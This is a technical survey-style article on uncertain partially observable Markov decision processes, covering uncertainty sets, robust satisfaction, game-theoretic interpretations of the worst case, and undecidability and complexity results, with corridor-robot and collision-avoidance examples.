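# Verification and Policy Synthesis for Uncertain Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes

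## What is an uncertain POMDP, and what does a guarantee about one say?

An uncertain partially observable Markov decision process (uncertain POMDP) is a model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions without seeing the true state of its surroundings or knowing the exact probabilities involved. The agent gets sensor readings that depend on the state but do not reveal it. The model has a set of allowed values for the chance that an action works or that a reading is wrong, instead of the single number an ordinary POMDP uses. Researchers in artificial intelligence, operations research and formal verification (the part of computer science that proves systems correct) use these models, which many call robust POMDPs, to find decision rules that meet a requirement under every allowed value.

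Aircraft collision avoidance is a typical use of uncertain POMDPs. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that advises pilots on altitude and speed. The system's designers have only unreliable data on how fast pilots react, and they do not know exactly how often the system receives false readings about other aircraft. In a spacecraft navigation example, *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) puts bounds on the probability that describes a human operator's responsiveness, because one fixed value can hardly fit several different operators.

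A much smaller example is enough to illustrate the definitions. A robot stands before a corridor that is clear or blocked, each with probability 1/2. Its sensor reads "clear" or "blocked" and is right with a probability somewhere between 0.75 and 0.90. The robot succeeds by entering a clear corridor or turning back from a blocked one, and fails otherwise.

### States, readings and beliefs

If the robot can see everything and all probabilities are exact, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set S of states, a start state s₀, a finite set A of actions, a reward or cost R(s, a) for each action in each state, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on s and a, not on earlier states or actions.

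A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, on which one can compute the probability of success or the expected cost. As Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, their survey of the fully observable theory, for many objectives an MDP has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state and needs no memory or randomness.

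If the agent cannot see the state, the MDP becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP). It adds a finite set Z of observations and an observation function O, where O(s, z) is the probability of observing z in state s. (Many authors let O depend on the last action too. The corridor example needs this because the agent gets a reading only after the action *look*.) States that produce the same observation look identical to the agent, so a policy has to treat them alike unless the agent can distinguish them by the history.

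What the agent can do with its history is keep a belief, a probability distribution b over the hidden states. After an action a and an observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, z) · Σₛ b(s) P(s, a, s′) / Pr(z | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state s′ after the action. This is multiplied by O(s′, z), the probability of the reading z in that state, and divided by the numerator summed over all s′ so that the beliefs add up to one. Suppose the sensor's accuracy is exactly 0.85, the figure on the robot's data sheet, and the belief starts at 1/2 for each state. A reading of "clear" gives the clear state a weight of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the blocked state 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the belief that the corridor is clear rises to 0.425/0.5 = 0.85. A second "clear" raises it to 0.97 if the errors are independent.

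In an ordinary POMDP, the belief contains everything in the history that matters for the decision. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) recall the standard result that an optimal policy is the solution of an MDP whose states are the infinitely many beliefs. Updating a belief requires exact probabilities, which an uncertain POMDP lacks. If a sensor's accuracy can be anywhere in [0.75, 0.90], a single "clear" reading is consistent with every belief from 0.75 to 0.90, and the agent has no rule for choosing among them.

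In general, a policy for a POMDP maps each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. Histories grow without limit, so practical methods restrict the policy's memory. A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory nodes and two rules. In node n, on observation z, the action rule γ(n, z) gives a distribution over actions. Once the controller has chosen action a, the update rule η(n, z, a) gives a distribution over the next node. A controller with a single node is called memoryless because its action distribution depends only on the current observation.

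Finite memory requires little extra theory. Cubuktepe and colleagues pair every state of the model with every memory node, and a memoryless policy on the enlarged model then acts as a finite-memory controller on the original. Doubling the number of memory nodes doubles the number of states in the enlarged model.

### Ignorance about the probabilities

The corridor example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Even an engineer who knew the sensor's accuracy exactly could not predict the next reading. This randomness in the world is called aleatoric uncertainty, and ordinary probabilities describe it well. The engineer also does not know the sensor's accuracy, which has a definite value that more testing would narrow down. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and the uncertainty set represents it.

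One way to handle uncertain transition probabilities is to collect all plausible transition functions in a set and judge a policy by its worst result over that set. A simpler way is to estimate each probability and solve an ordinary model with the estimates. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why this is risky even for an agent that sees the state. The value of a policy depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under the estimates may not do well under other probabilities, even close ones.

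Formally, an uncertain POMDP is a tuple

M = (S, s₀, A, 𝒫, Z, O, R)

in which 𝒫, the uncertainty set, takes the place of the single transition function P. Each P in 𝒫 must give a valid probability distribution for every state and action. Choosing one yields an ordinary POMDP, written M[P], and the nominal model is the M[P] that the designer would have used for want of anything better. It is common to imagine an opponent, nature, who picks P so as to make the agent do as badly as possible. Nobody need believe in a hostile world to use this device; it is a way of talking about a minimum.

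The definition in Cubuktepe and colleagues allows uncertain observation probabilities as well. These need no separate treatment, because one can store the reading in the state. Replace the states by pairs (s, z), let the agent observe the second component, and set

P′((s, z), a, (s′, z′)) = P(s, a, s′) · O(s′, z′)

Uncertainty about the sensor is now uncertainty about transitions. In the corridor, the action *look* leads from the clear state to (clear, reads "clear") with probability p and to (clear, reads "blocked") with probability 1 − p, where p is the sensor's unknown accuracy. From the blocked state, it leads to (blocked, reads "blocked") with probability p and to (blocked, reads "clear") with probability 1 − p. The robot sees only the reading. The number of states grows by at most a factor of |Z|, and O becomes a function that assigns one observation to each state.

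When transitions and observations are both uncertain, the new probability is a product of two unknowns. The same O(s′, z′) appears in every transition into s′, so choices that were independent before may become dependent. Bovy and colleagues allow for this dependence by describing transitions and observations with one joint function over shared variables. Giving the reading its own step, as *look* does, avoids the problem.

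### What the uncertainty set can look like

The simplest choice is to give each probability a lower and an upper bound, which makes the model an interval POMDP. The probabilities of all outcomes of an action must still sum to one, and this can rule out part of an interval. Lecture slides from the developers of PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models against requirements, give the example of two outcomes with the intervals [0.1, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.8]. Because the two probabilities must sum to one, only values in [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8] are possible.

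Intervals are popular partly because statistical estimation produces them. If an outcome occurs k times in N independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true probability within d = √(ln(2/β) / 2N) of k/N, with probability at least 1 − β. For the corridor sensor, 328 test readings give d ≈ 0.075 at 95% confidence, so a test with about 82.5% correct readings would produce the interval [0.75, 0.90]. Counting correct readings requires knowing the true state during the test. An engineer can arrange this for a sensor by placing the robot in front of corridors she has inspected, but a pilot's state of attention is much harder to determine.

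A convex polytope is a set described by finitely many linear inequalities. These can bound each probability separately or constrain several together, for example by requiring missed obstacles to be at least twice as frequent as false alarms, or by limiting a distribution's total deviation from its estimate. Interval bounds also define a polytope when combined with the condition that the probabilities sum to one. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) assumes one polytope for each state and action, described by a finite list of its corners, and calls this standard in the algorithmic study of such models.

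In a parametric set, the probabilities are functions of a few shared unknowns. The corridor example is strictly parametric, because the same p governs the readings in a clear and in a blocked corridor. Treating the unknown action probabilities of a finite-state controller as parameters also turns an ordinary POMDP into a parametric Markov chain. Junges, Jansen and colleagues showed in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) that computing a randomised controller is equivalent to finding suitable parameter values in such a chain, and just as hard.

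Finally, the set may be a finite list of complete models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and Probine, 2025) is motivated by cases where several experts disagree about how to model a problem. It shows that such a list can be recast as a POMDP with a set of possible starting beliefs. Intuitively, the models become separate copies within one POMDP, and the agent isn't told which copy it is in, so nature chooses a model by choosing where the agent starts. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) studies the same kind of list and notes that it can approximate a continuous set to finite precision. For the corridor, the list might contain models with accuracies of 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90.

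Nearly everything that follows depends on whether the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. 𝒫 is then a product of separate sets 𝒫(s, a). A weaker version, s-rectangularity, lets nature's choices for actions in the same state depend on each other. Interval sets are rectangular, but finite lists of models usually are not, because choosing a model in one state means using it in every state.

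The corridor set is not rectangular either, because p appears in the transitions from two different states. One can make it rectangular by letting the accuracy be p₁ in a clear corridor and p₂ in a blocked one, each anywhere in [0.75, 0.90]. This only adds models, so whatever holds for the whole enlarged set holds for the original one. But a requirement that holds for the original set can fail for the enlarged one, and then it can't be proved this way. Suppose the robot enters exactly when the sensor reads "clear", and must enter with probability at least 0.45. With a shared accuracy it enters with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. With separate accuracies nature can choose p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.90, which gives ½ · 0.75 + ½ · 0.10 = 0.425, and the requirement fails. Rectangular sets make computation easier because nature's worst choice splits into small separate problems, at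 least when the state is visible.

The other property is that the set is graph-preserving, meaning that each transition is possible under all admissible probabilities or under none. For intervals, this means that each one either has a lower bound above zero or is exactly [0, 0]. The PRISM slides show why this matters with an action that the agent can repeat forever and that reaches the goal with a probability between ε and 0.1 on each attempt. The agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 if ε is positive, however small, but may never reach it if ε is zero. Suilen and colleagues exclude zeros from their 2020 method for this reason, and remark that the problem with zeros allowed is different and theoretically harder.

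The corridor set satisfies the condition, since every reading has a probability between 0.10 and 0.90. The condition is harder to justify with real data. The slides' method for building intervals from counts raises any lower bound below a small ε to ε, which is legitimate only if the modeller already knows which transitions exist.

### Origins

Planning against a set of transition probabilities is older than the current terminology. Grand-Clément traces it to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) introduced the version with upper and lower bounds. Their journal article, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents it as an efficiently solvable special case of MDPs with imprecise parameters. In 2005, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed dynamic programming for the worst case over rectangular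 sets.

Later work added hidden states. Itoh and Nakamura (2007), in *Partially observable Markov decision processes with imprecise parameters*, let both transition and observation probabilities be imprecise, partly for speed. They showed that imprecision can reduce the computation needed to solve a POMDP. Burns and Brock published a sampling-based approach in the same year. Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, proved that the best worst-case reward is a convex function of the belief and used this to build a convergent algorithm. Suilen and colleagues (2020) were, to their knowledge, the first to compute policies for uncertain POMDPs under temporal logic requirements.

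### Requirements and robust satisfaction

A specification combines a property of the run with a threshold. A reachability specification, written P≥λ(◇T), requires that the agent reach a set T of target states with probability at least λ. A safety specification requires that the agent stay out of a set of bad states with probability at least λ, which is equivalent to reaching that set with probability at most 1 − λ. An expected-cost specification, written E≤κ(◇G), requires that the average cost up to the goal set G be at most κ. For their reward version, Cubuktepe and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches the goal, which keeps the total well defined.

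Many requirements involve an order of events, such as "reach zone 1 without passing through zone 3, and after that reach zone 4". Engineers write these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. One can turn such a formula into a finite automaton, which tracks progress during a run. The automaton for this example has four states: waiting for zone 1, waiting for zone 4, done, and failed. Replacing each state s of the model with a pair (s, q), where q is the automaton's current state, turns the requirement into reachability of a pair with q = done. In a POMDP, the agent may be unable to see q, because q depends on zones it may not recognise. Requirements without a finishing point, such as returning to a charging station again and again, need automata with a more complex acceptance rule. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic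 Games* (2026) deals with that class.

The central definition is now short. A policy σ robustly satisfies a specification φ if σ satisfies φ in M[P] for every P in 𝒫. For a reachability specification this means that the smallest success probability over the set, the robust value of σ, is at least λ. (Whether nature fixes P once for the whole run or may change it at every step can alter that value, though not in a corridor where the robot looks once.)

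A single policy has to work for every model, which is a stronger requirement than having a good policy for each one. For example, a robot's corridor sensor may have crossed wires, so that its accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. If the robot knew which, it could succeed 90% of the time in either case, by trusting the sensor in the first and doing the opposite of what it reads in the second. Because it does not know, no policy can guarantee more than a 50% chance of success after a single reading.

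The robot with the original sensor must now succeed with probability at least 0.8. The obvious policy is to look once and act on the reading. It succeeds exactly when the reading is right, so its success probability is ½p + ½p = p, the sensor's accuracy. The policy satisfies the specification in the nominal model, where p = 0.85, but does not satisfy it robustly, because p can be as low as 0.75.

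The inverse problem is to find how far the sensor can deviate from its nominal behaviour before a given policy misses its threshold. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies this problem, which does not require knowing the uncertainty set in advance. In the corridor example, the sensor's accuracy can drop by 0.05, from 0.85 to 0.80, and the engineer has to judge whether that margin is enough.

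A robust guarantee holds in reality if the uncertainty set contains the true probabilities, because the true result then cannot be worse than the worst case over the set. If the engineer built the set from test data so that it contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the guarantee also holds with at least 95% confidence. Grand-Clément sets this argument as an exercise for MDPs, and it carries over unchanged to models with hidden states. In a model with many uncertain transitions, the engineer has to divide the permitted error probability among them, which widens every interval. Intervals don't protect against mistakes in the model's structure, such as omitting a third condition of the corridor or treating sensor errors as independent when they come in runs.

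No policy that takes only one reading can meet the requirement of 0.8, even with randomisation. If the robot enters with probability x after "clear" and y after "blocked", its chance of success is ½[1 + (2p − 1)(x − y)]. Since p is above one half, this is largest at x = 1 and y = 0. That is the obvious policy, whose worst-case chance of success is 0.75. To reach 0.8 robustly, the robot has to take more than one reading and remember the results, for instance by taking three and following the majority.

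## What does the worst case mean when the state is hidden?

A robot that takes three readings and follows the majority succeeds with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of its sensor. At the worst accuracy, 0.75, this is about 0.84, so the policy robustly meets the requirement of 0.8. The formula assumes that all three readings have the same accuracy. Letting the accuracy vary between readings would not change the worst case here, because a more accurate reading always makes a correct majority more likely, so nature would choose 0.75 every time. In many other models it would change the worst case, and the worst-case value then has no clear meaning until the modeller specifies what nature may do during a run.

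### Two rules of the game

Bovy and colleagues (2024) treat an uncertain POMDP as a game between the agent and nature over the expected reward. In each round, the agent picks an action, nature picks values for the unknown probabilities, and chance picks the next state using those values. Nature's own history contains its observations, the agent's past actions and nature's past choices. The agent never sees the values nature picks, and nature need not see the true state.

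The modeller still has to settle two rules. One is when nature's choices become binding, which Bovy and colleagues call stickiness. Under full stickiness, nature fixes every unknown probability at its first move, as in static uncertainty. Under zero stickiness, nature can change the probabilities at every step.

Their example is a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with a probability that is unknown but stays the same for the whole flight. Wind also pushes the drone off course, with probabilities that change as the wind does. Some cases fall in between. If a city is still testing where to put monitors in its no-fly zones, the drone's chance of detection can vary during the trials but becomes fixed once the city settles on the positions. To cover such cases, the model includes a function that takes an unknown probability, nature's current observations and the agent's action,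 and returns 1 if the probability's value stays fixed from then on and 0 if it can still change.

The other rule is the order of play. If the agent moves first, nature sees the current action before it picks the probabilities, whereas if nature moves first, it learns the action only afterwards. Because the agent never sees nature's choice, a game in which nature moves first is equivalent to one in which both move at once. The simplest form of robust satisfaction, where one unknown model P holds for the whole run, corresponds to full stickiness with nature moving first.

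### Why the history helps nature

Iyengar proved in 2005 that if the agent can see the state and the uncertainty set is rectangular, fixed and changing probabilities give the same optimal value for finite-horizon and discounted rewards. The agent needs no memory in this setting, so nature gains nothing by changing the probabilities when the agent returns to a state. Grand-Clément notes that in the discounted case, nature has a best strategy that depends only on the current state, so knowing the history doesn't help it.

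This reasoning fails when the state is hidden. The agent acts on its history, so it may behave differently on two visits to the same state, and the worst-case probabilities may also differ between those visits. Bovy and colleagues demonstrate this with a small model whose uncertainty set is rectangular.

Both players first see a signal, which we can call white or black, each with probability 1/2. After black, the hidden state is always B. After white, it is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The process then moves once more, and the agent chooses between actions a and b knowing only the signal:

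- From A, the process moves with probability p to a state where a pays 200, and otherwise to one where b pays 100.
- From B, it moves with probability q to a state where b pays 200, and otherwise to one where a pays 100.

All other combinations pay nothing. Nature chooses p and q, and q can be as low as 0.1.

Suppose that nature may use a different q after each signal. After black, the agent's best policy is to play a with probability 2/3, which earns 66⅔ on average whatever q is. After white, its best policy is to play a with probability 1/3. This policy earns 66⅔ in state A whatever p is, and 33⅓ + 100q in state B. Nature therefore sets q to 0.1, and the agent earns 43⅓ in state B. The average after white is 0.9 · 66⅔ + 0.1 · 43⅓ = 64⅓, and the value of the whole game is 65½.

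If q is fixed, nature has to use the same value after both signals. A low q hurts the agent after white but raises the payoff of action a after black. The agent can exploit this by increasing the probability of a after black from 2/3 to 7/10. It then earns 70 − 10q after black and 63⅓ + 10q after white. The q terms cancel in the average, so the agent gets 66⅔ for every q. If q could change, nature would respond to this policy with 0.1 after white and a value above 1/3 after black, and the agent would get less than 65½.

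The gap is less than 2% in this model. It is wider in an extension of the model, whose value is about 74.0 under full stickiness and 70.8 under zero stickiness. Between these extremes, the value is 71.9 if an unknown binds as soon as nature's latest observation and the agent's action indicate that it may have influenced a transition.

### Who moves first

The order of play can matter far more. In another example from Bovy and colleagues, the agent chooses once between two actions. Action a gives a reward of 300 with probability p, and action b gives the same reward with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

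If the agent moves first, nature sees the action and then chooses p. It chooses p = 0.1 after a and p = 0.9 after b, so either action is worth 0.1 · 300 = 30. Randomising does not help, because nature sees which action was drawn.

If nature moves first, the agent can toss a fair coin between the actions. It then earns ½ · 300p + ½ · 300(1 − p) = 150, whatever p is. It cannot guarantee more, because nature can choose p = 0.5 and make both actions worth 150. The same model therefore has a value of 30 or 150, depending on who moves first, which many descriptions of a planning problem would leave out.

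The state in this example is fully observable. The gap arises because both actions share the unknown p, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. If each action had its own unknown, nature could set both success probabilities to 0.1 in advance, and the value would be 30 in either order.

Independence between actions is not enough to remove the effect if the same unknown appears in several states. Bovy and colleagues give an example with fixed probabilities and an unknown p between 0.1 and 0.4. Starting with a is worth 300p and starting with b is worth 60 − 50p, provided both players make their best remaining choices. If nature sees the first action before choosing p, it chooses p = 0.1 after a and p = 0.4 after b, so the agent can get at most 40, by playing b. If nature must choose p first, the agent plays a with probability 1/7 and gets an expected 51 3/7 for every p.

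### The game written out

To make use of existing theory, Bovy and colleagues translate the uncertain POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, in which two players with limited views take turns and chance determines what follows. When the agent moves first, the translation works as follows:

1. A position for the agent is a pair (s, f), where s is the state and f records the values that already bind nature.
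2. The agent's action a leads to a position (s, f, a), where it is nature's turn.
3. Nature picks values that agree with f. Chance draws the next state s′ from the resulting probabilities, the record becomes f′, and play continues from (s′, f′).

They prove that the runs, histories and policies of the two models correspond one to one and that corresponding policies have equal values.

Stickiness also affects the number of positions in the translated game. Under zero stickiness, the record stays empty, so the game has only |S| + |S|·|A| positions, although nature has infinitely many options at each turn. Under full stickiness, nature has infinitely many options only at its first turn, but each option leads to a separate continuation of the game, so the number of positions is infinite.

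If the probabilities can change at each step and each uncertainty set is a polytope, nature does not need infinitely many actions. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) gives nature only the corners of the polytope as actions. Nature can produce any other point in the polytope by randomising over the corners, because it draws again at each step. With fixed probabilities, drawing one corner at the start is not the same as fixing a point between the corners. For example, a sensor that is either always right or always wrong, with equal chances, behaves very differently from one that guesses each time.

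Latha and colleagues were the first to also prove the reverse translation, from games to uncertain POMDPs. Nature in such a game may observe something between the agent's action and its own move, while nature in an uncertain POMDP must respond to the action at once. They therefore insert a dummy state in which the agent has only one action, so that nature can observe before choosing. Their result covers omega-regular requirements, and *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* extends it to rewards. Both works assume rectangular polytopes, changing probabilities and an agent that moves first. Under those assumptions, decidability results transfer between the two kinds of model.

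The game view also helps to answer whether a best policy exists at all. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Bovy and colleagues prove that one exists for every finite horizon, whatever the stickiness and order of play. The usual theorems do not apply, because nature has infinitely many options. The proof instead lets each player randomise once, at the start, over complete deterministic plans. Over a finite horizon the agent has only finitely many such plans, and the expected reward is linear in each player's mixture. This gives a convex game of a type with known conditions for an equilibrium. It follows that the agent has an optimal policy. (The values 30 and 150 do not contradict this, since they are the equilibrium values of two different games.)

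Bovy and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. If R is the largest absolute reward and γ the discount factor, stopping after N steps changes the total discounted reward by at most γᴺR/(1 − γ). *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, a later paper, uses this bound to approximate the value to any precision, but does not settle whether an equilibrium exists.

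The same bound, together with the finite-horizon theorem, answers part of the open question. The highest value the agent can guarantee and the lowest value nature can hold it to both lie within γᴺR/(1 − γ) of the value of the N-step game, for every N, so they must be equal. This argument does not provide a pair of policies that attains the common value. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) obtains such a pair for a similar model, in which the opponent tampers with the agent's view of the state rather than the transition probabilities. Its proof takes the limit of equilibria of the N-step games as N grows. *Partially Observable Discrete-time Discounted Markov Games with General Utility* (2022) proves that optimal policies exist in a related class of games between two opposed players. Neither theorem is stated for uncertain POMDPs.

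### Which guarantees carry over

A guarantee against a more powerful nature also holds against a less powerful one, but the reverse need not be true. If nature may change the probabilities, it may also keep them fixed, so for any given policy, the worst result against changing probabilities is no better than the worst result against fixed ones. Similarly, if nature sees the agent's action, it can ignore it. A success probability of 0.8 proved for changing probabilities with the agent moving first thus holds under every other combination of the two rules. Verifiers checking a finite-state controller can therefore use a bound for the changing case as a safe bound for the fixed one.

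The reverse does not hold, and the loss can be large. In the example of the robot whose sensor may have crossed wires, the sensor's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose the robot first points the sensor at a known wall. If the sensor reads "blocked", the robot treats the next reading as correct, and otherwise it treats the next reading as wrong. It succeeds if both readings are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 with either wiring. If nature could switch the wires between the readings, the probability would fall to 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18.

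Assuming that probabilities change can also be too pessimistic. If nature can switch the wires before each reading, no policy can guarantee more than 0.5, because nature could decide each time by tossing a fair coin, which would make the readings worthless. A planner that makes this assumption would therefore reject a robot that actually succeeds 82% of the time. In their later work on finite lists of models, where nature must keep the model it picks, Bovy and colleagues give this as a reason not to use methods designed for changing probabilities, which they call unsuitable or overly conservative in that setting.

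Most earlier methods make one of these assumptions without stating it. Bovy and colleagues classified them in 2024 and found only two combinations. Osogami's 2015 algorithm, *Robust action selection in partially observable Markov decision processes with model uncertainty* (Chamie and Mostafa, 2018) and *Distributionally robust partially observable Markov decision process* (Nakao, Jiang and Shen, 2021) all assume changing probabilities and an agent that moves first. Nakao and colleagues also let the agent observe nature's earlier choices. The two convex-optimisation methods, by Suilen and colleagues (2020) and Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), assume fixed probabilities and a nature that moves first.

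Saghafian's *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes* (2018) poses a problem with one true model, unknown but fixed from the start, but its algorithm lets the model change at every step after the agent has acted. If nature were purely adversarial, this mismatch would not compromise safety, because the algorithm would only underestimate what a policy achieves. Nature is not purely adversarial in Saghafian's formulation, so this argument does not apply directly.

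In the collision-avoidance example, the convex-optimisation methods aim for a guarantee that covers a pilot whose responsiveness is unknown but constant throughout the encounter. Under this assumption, the guarantee does not cover a pilot who becomes slower during the encounter. An engineer who expects the pilot to slow down needs a bound that holds when the probabilities change, or a model that includes fatigue in the state.

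## Which of these problems can an algorithm solve?

When a run has no time limit, no algorithm can decide, for every uncertain POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy meets the threshold robustly. This is true whichever rules nature follows. The obstacle is the hidden state, which remains even when all probabilities are known. Suilen and colleagues allow an interval to be a single point, and an interval POMDP with only such intervals is an ordinary POMDP. An algorithm for uncertain POMDPs would therefore solve ordinary ones too, and Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999, and at greater length in 2003, that no algorithm can do that.

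### A blind agent

Their proof uses POMDPs in which every state gives the same observation. The agent learns nothing during the run, so a policy without randomness is just a list of actions. Computer scientists had studied this model since 1963 under the name of probabilistic finite automaton. Such an automaton reads a word letter by letter, and each letter moves it between states with fixed probabilities. Let π be the row of starting probabilities, Mₐ the matrix of transition probabilities for letter a, and f a column with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for each other state. The automaton accepts the word a₁a₂…aₘ with probability

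π · Mₐ₁ · Mₐ₂ · … · Mₐₘ · f

The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts any word with probability at least λ. It becomes a planning problem if the letters are the agent's actions and an extra action, *stop*, leads from accepting states to the goal and from all other states to a dead end. An agent that plays a word and then stops reaches the goal with the word's acceptance probability. Randomising does not help the agent, because its success probability is then an average over words, which can reach λ only if some word's acceptance probability does.

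The emptiness problem is undecidable: no algorithm answers it correctly for every automaton. Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, gives a short proof from Post's correspondence problem, which is also undecidable. That problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of binary strings, whether some sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, spells the same string in its first components as in its second. For the pairs (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 is a solution because both components spell 101110011.

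The proof turns any such puzzle into an automaton in three steps:

1. Build an automaton that accepts a binary string u with probability 0.u, read as a binary fraction. At each digit it halts with probability 1/2, accepting if the digit is 1 and rejecting if it is 0. A 1 in position i then adds 1/2ⁱ to the acceptance probability.
2. Let each letter stand for one pair of the puzzle. At the start, a fair coin decides whether the automaton reads the first components, or reads the second components with accepting and rejecting swapped. If a sequence spells u and v, the automaton accepts it with probability x = ½ · 0.u + ½ · (1 − 0.v), which is 1/2 exactly when the two fractions are equal. (Since 0.1 and 0.10 are the same fraction, the proof also has to make sure that the strings end in 1.)
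3. Run two independent copies of this automaton side by side, and accept if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. The probability is x(1 − x), which is 1/4 if x = 1/2 and smaller otherwise.

The final automaton accepts some word with probability at least 1/4 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. It accepts the solution 1, 3, 2, 3 with probability 1/4. It accepts the sequence 1, 3, which spells two different strings (1011 and 10111), with probability about 0.24976.

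Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, traces the undecidability of emptiness to a 1969 proof by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda. Textbooks often credit Azaria Paz, although Paz himself credited Nasu and Honda. Rote also shows that the problem remains undecidable even for one particular automaton with only seven states, when only the starting distribution varies. Adding a goal and a dead end to this automaton gives a blind POMDP with nine states and fixed, known transition probabilities. For this POMDP, no algorithm can tell from the initial belief whether the agent can reach the goal with probability at least 1/7.

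### Why a tolerance for error does not help

Condon and Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that approximation is impossible as well, so the difficulty is not limited to fine distinctions like the near miss of 0.24976. The value of an automaton is the least upper bound on its acceptance probability over all words. In Fijalkow's version of the result, no algorithm can distinguish automata with value 1 from automata with value at most 1/2. An algorithm that estimated the value with an error below 1/4 could distinguish them, so no such algorithm exists.

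The proof amplifies a small advantage. Suppose the original automaton accepts a word w with probability x. A new automaton starts each round by moving to a left or a right branch with equal probability. Each time the agent plays w, the automaton stays in the left branch with probability x and in the right branch with probability 1 − x. Otherwise the round starts over. After n repetitions of w, the agent plays an action that makes the automaton accept in the left branch and reject in the right one.

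With x = 0.6 and n = 10, if a round lasts until this action, it is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely to be in the left branch as in the right. Most rounds start over, but if the agent repeats the pattern often enough, it succeeds about 98% of the time. Increasing n brings the success probability as close to 1 as desired. If no word has a probability above 1/2, the left branch is never more likely than the right, and the agent succeeds with probability at most 1/2. An algorithm that could distinguish these two cases would solve the emptiness problem.

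Madani, Hanks and Condon extended the undecidability result to planning without a time limit, for total rewards with and without discounting, average rewards and the avoidance of bad states. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that cutting off the run after enough steps still approximates a discounted value, so with discounting, only the exact comparison with a threshold is undecidable.

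### A limited number of steps

If the run ends after k steps, a program can in principle try every deterministic policy, so the question is how much time and memory it needs. Three classes of problems matter here. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers each have a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time. EXPTIME contains those solvable in exponential time. Each class contains the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates to it in polynomial time.

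Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning for k steps is PSPACE-complete in a POMDP, whereas an agent that sees the state can plan in polynomial time. Their proof encodes a game in which the agent and chance take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, which consists of many clauses. Chance secretly picks one clause at the beginning, and the agent wins if the final assignment satisfies it. Because the agent does not know the clause, it can only be certain of winning if it can satisfy all of them, whatever values chance picks. Deciding whether it can do this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. (The result counts k itself as part of the input's size. If the input gives k in binary, so that a few digits describe a very long run, Brice and colleagues know of no exact answer.)

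Brice and colleagues show that planning for k steps is still PSPACE-complete when the model is uncertain and the agent plans against the worst model in a finite list. This is hard to prove because the agent may now need to randomise, as in the earlier example where tossing a coin between two actions raised the guaranteed reward from 30 to 150.

A policy has an expected reward in each of n models, so it can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Choosing at random among deterministic policies gives the points between theirs. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of n deterministic policies is enough to match any guarantee in n models. An algorithm can therefore guess n policies and check whether some mixture of them meets the threshold. Writing down a whole policy would take exponential memory, since it needs an action for every history. The algorithm instead guesses one action at a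 time, computes the n expected rewards of the part of the policy that follows, and keeps only those numbers.

Brice and colleagues also built a faster algorithm that may use exponential memory. On a standard benchmark in which a robot collects rock samples, it solved a problem with 574 states, 35 possible models and 5 steps in 13 minutes. The longest run it handled had 7 steps, and the number of steps affected computing time most. An earlier algorithm by Bovy and colleagues exceeded the one-hour limit on both problems.

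A list of models leaves the general problem in the same complexity class but can make easier special cases much harder. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that when the agent always sees the state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time with one model but is PSPACE-complete with several. This holds even when the models differ only in which label each state shows, because the agent then can't tell which state a label refers to.

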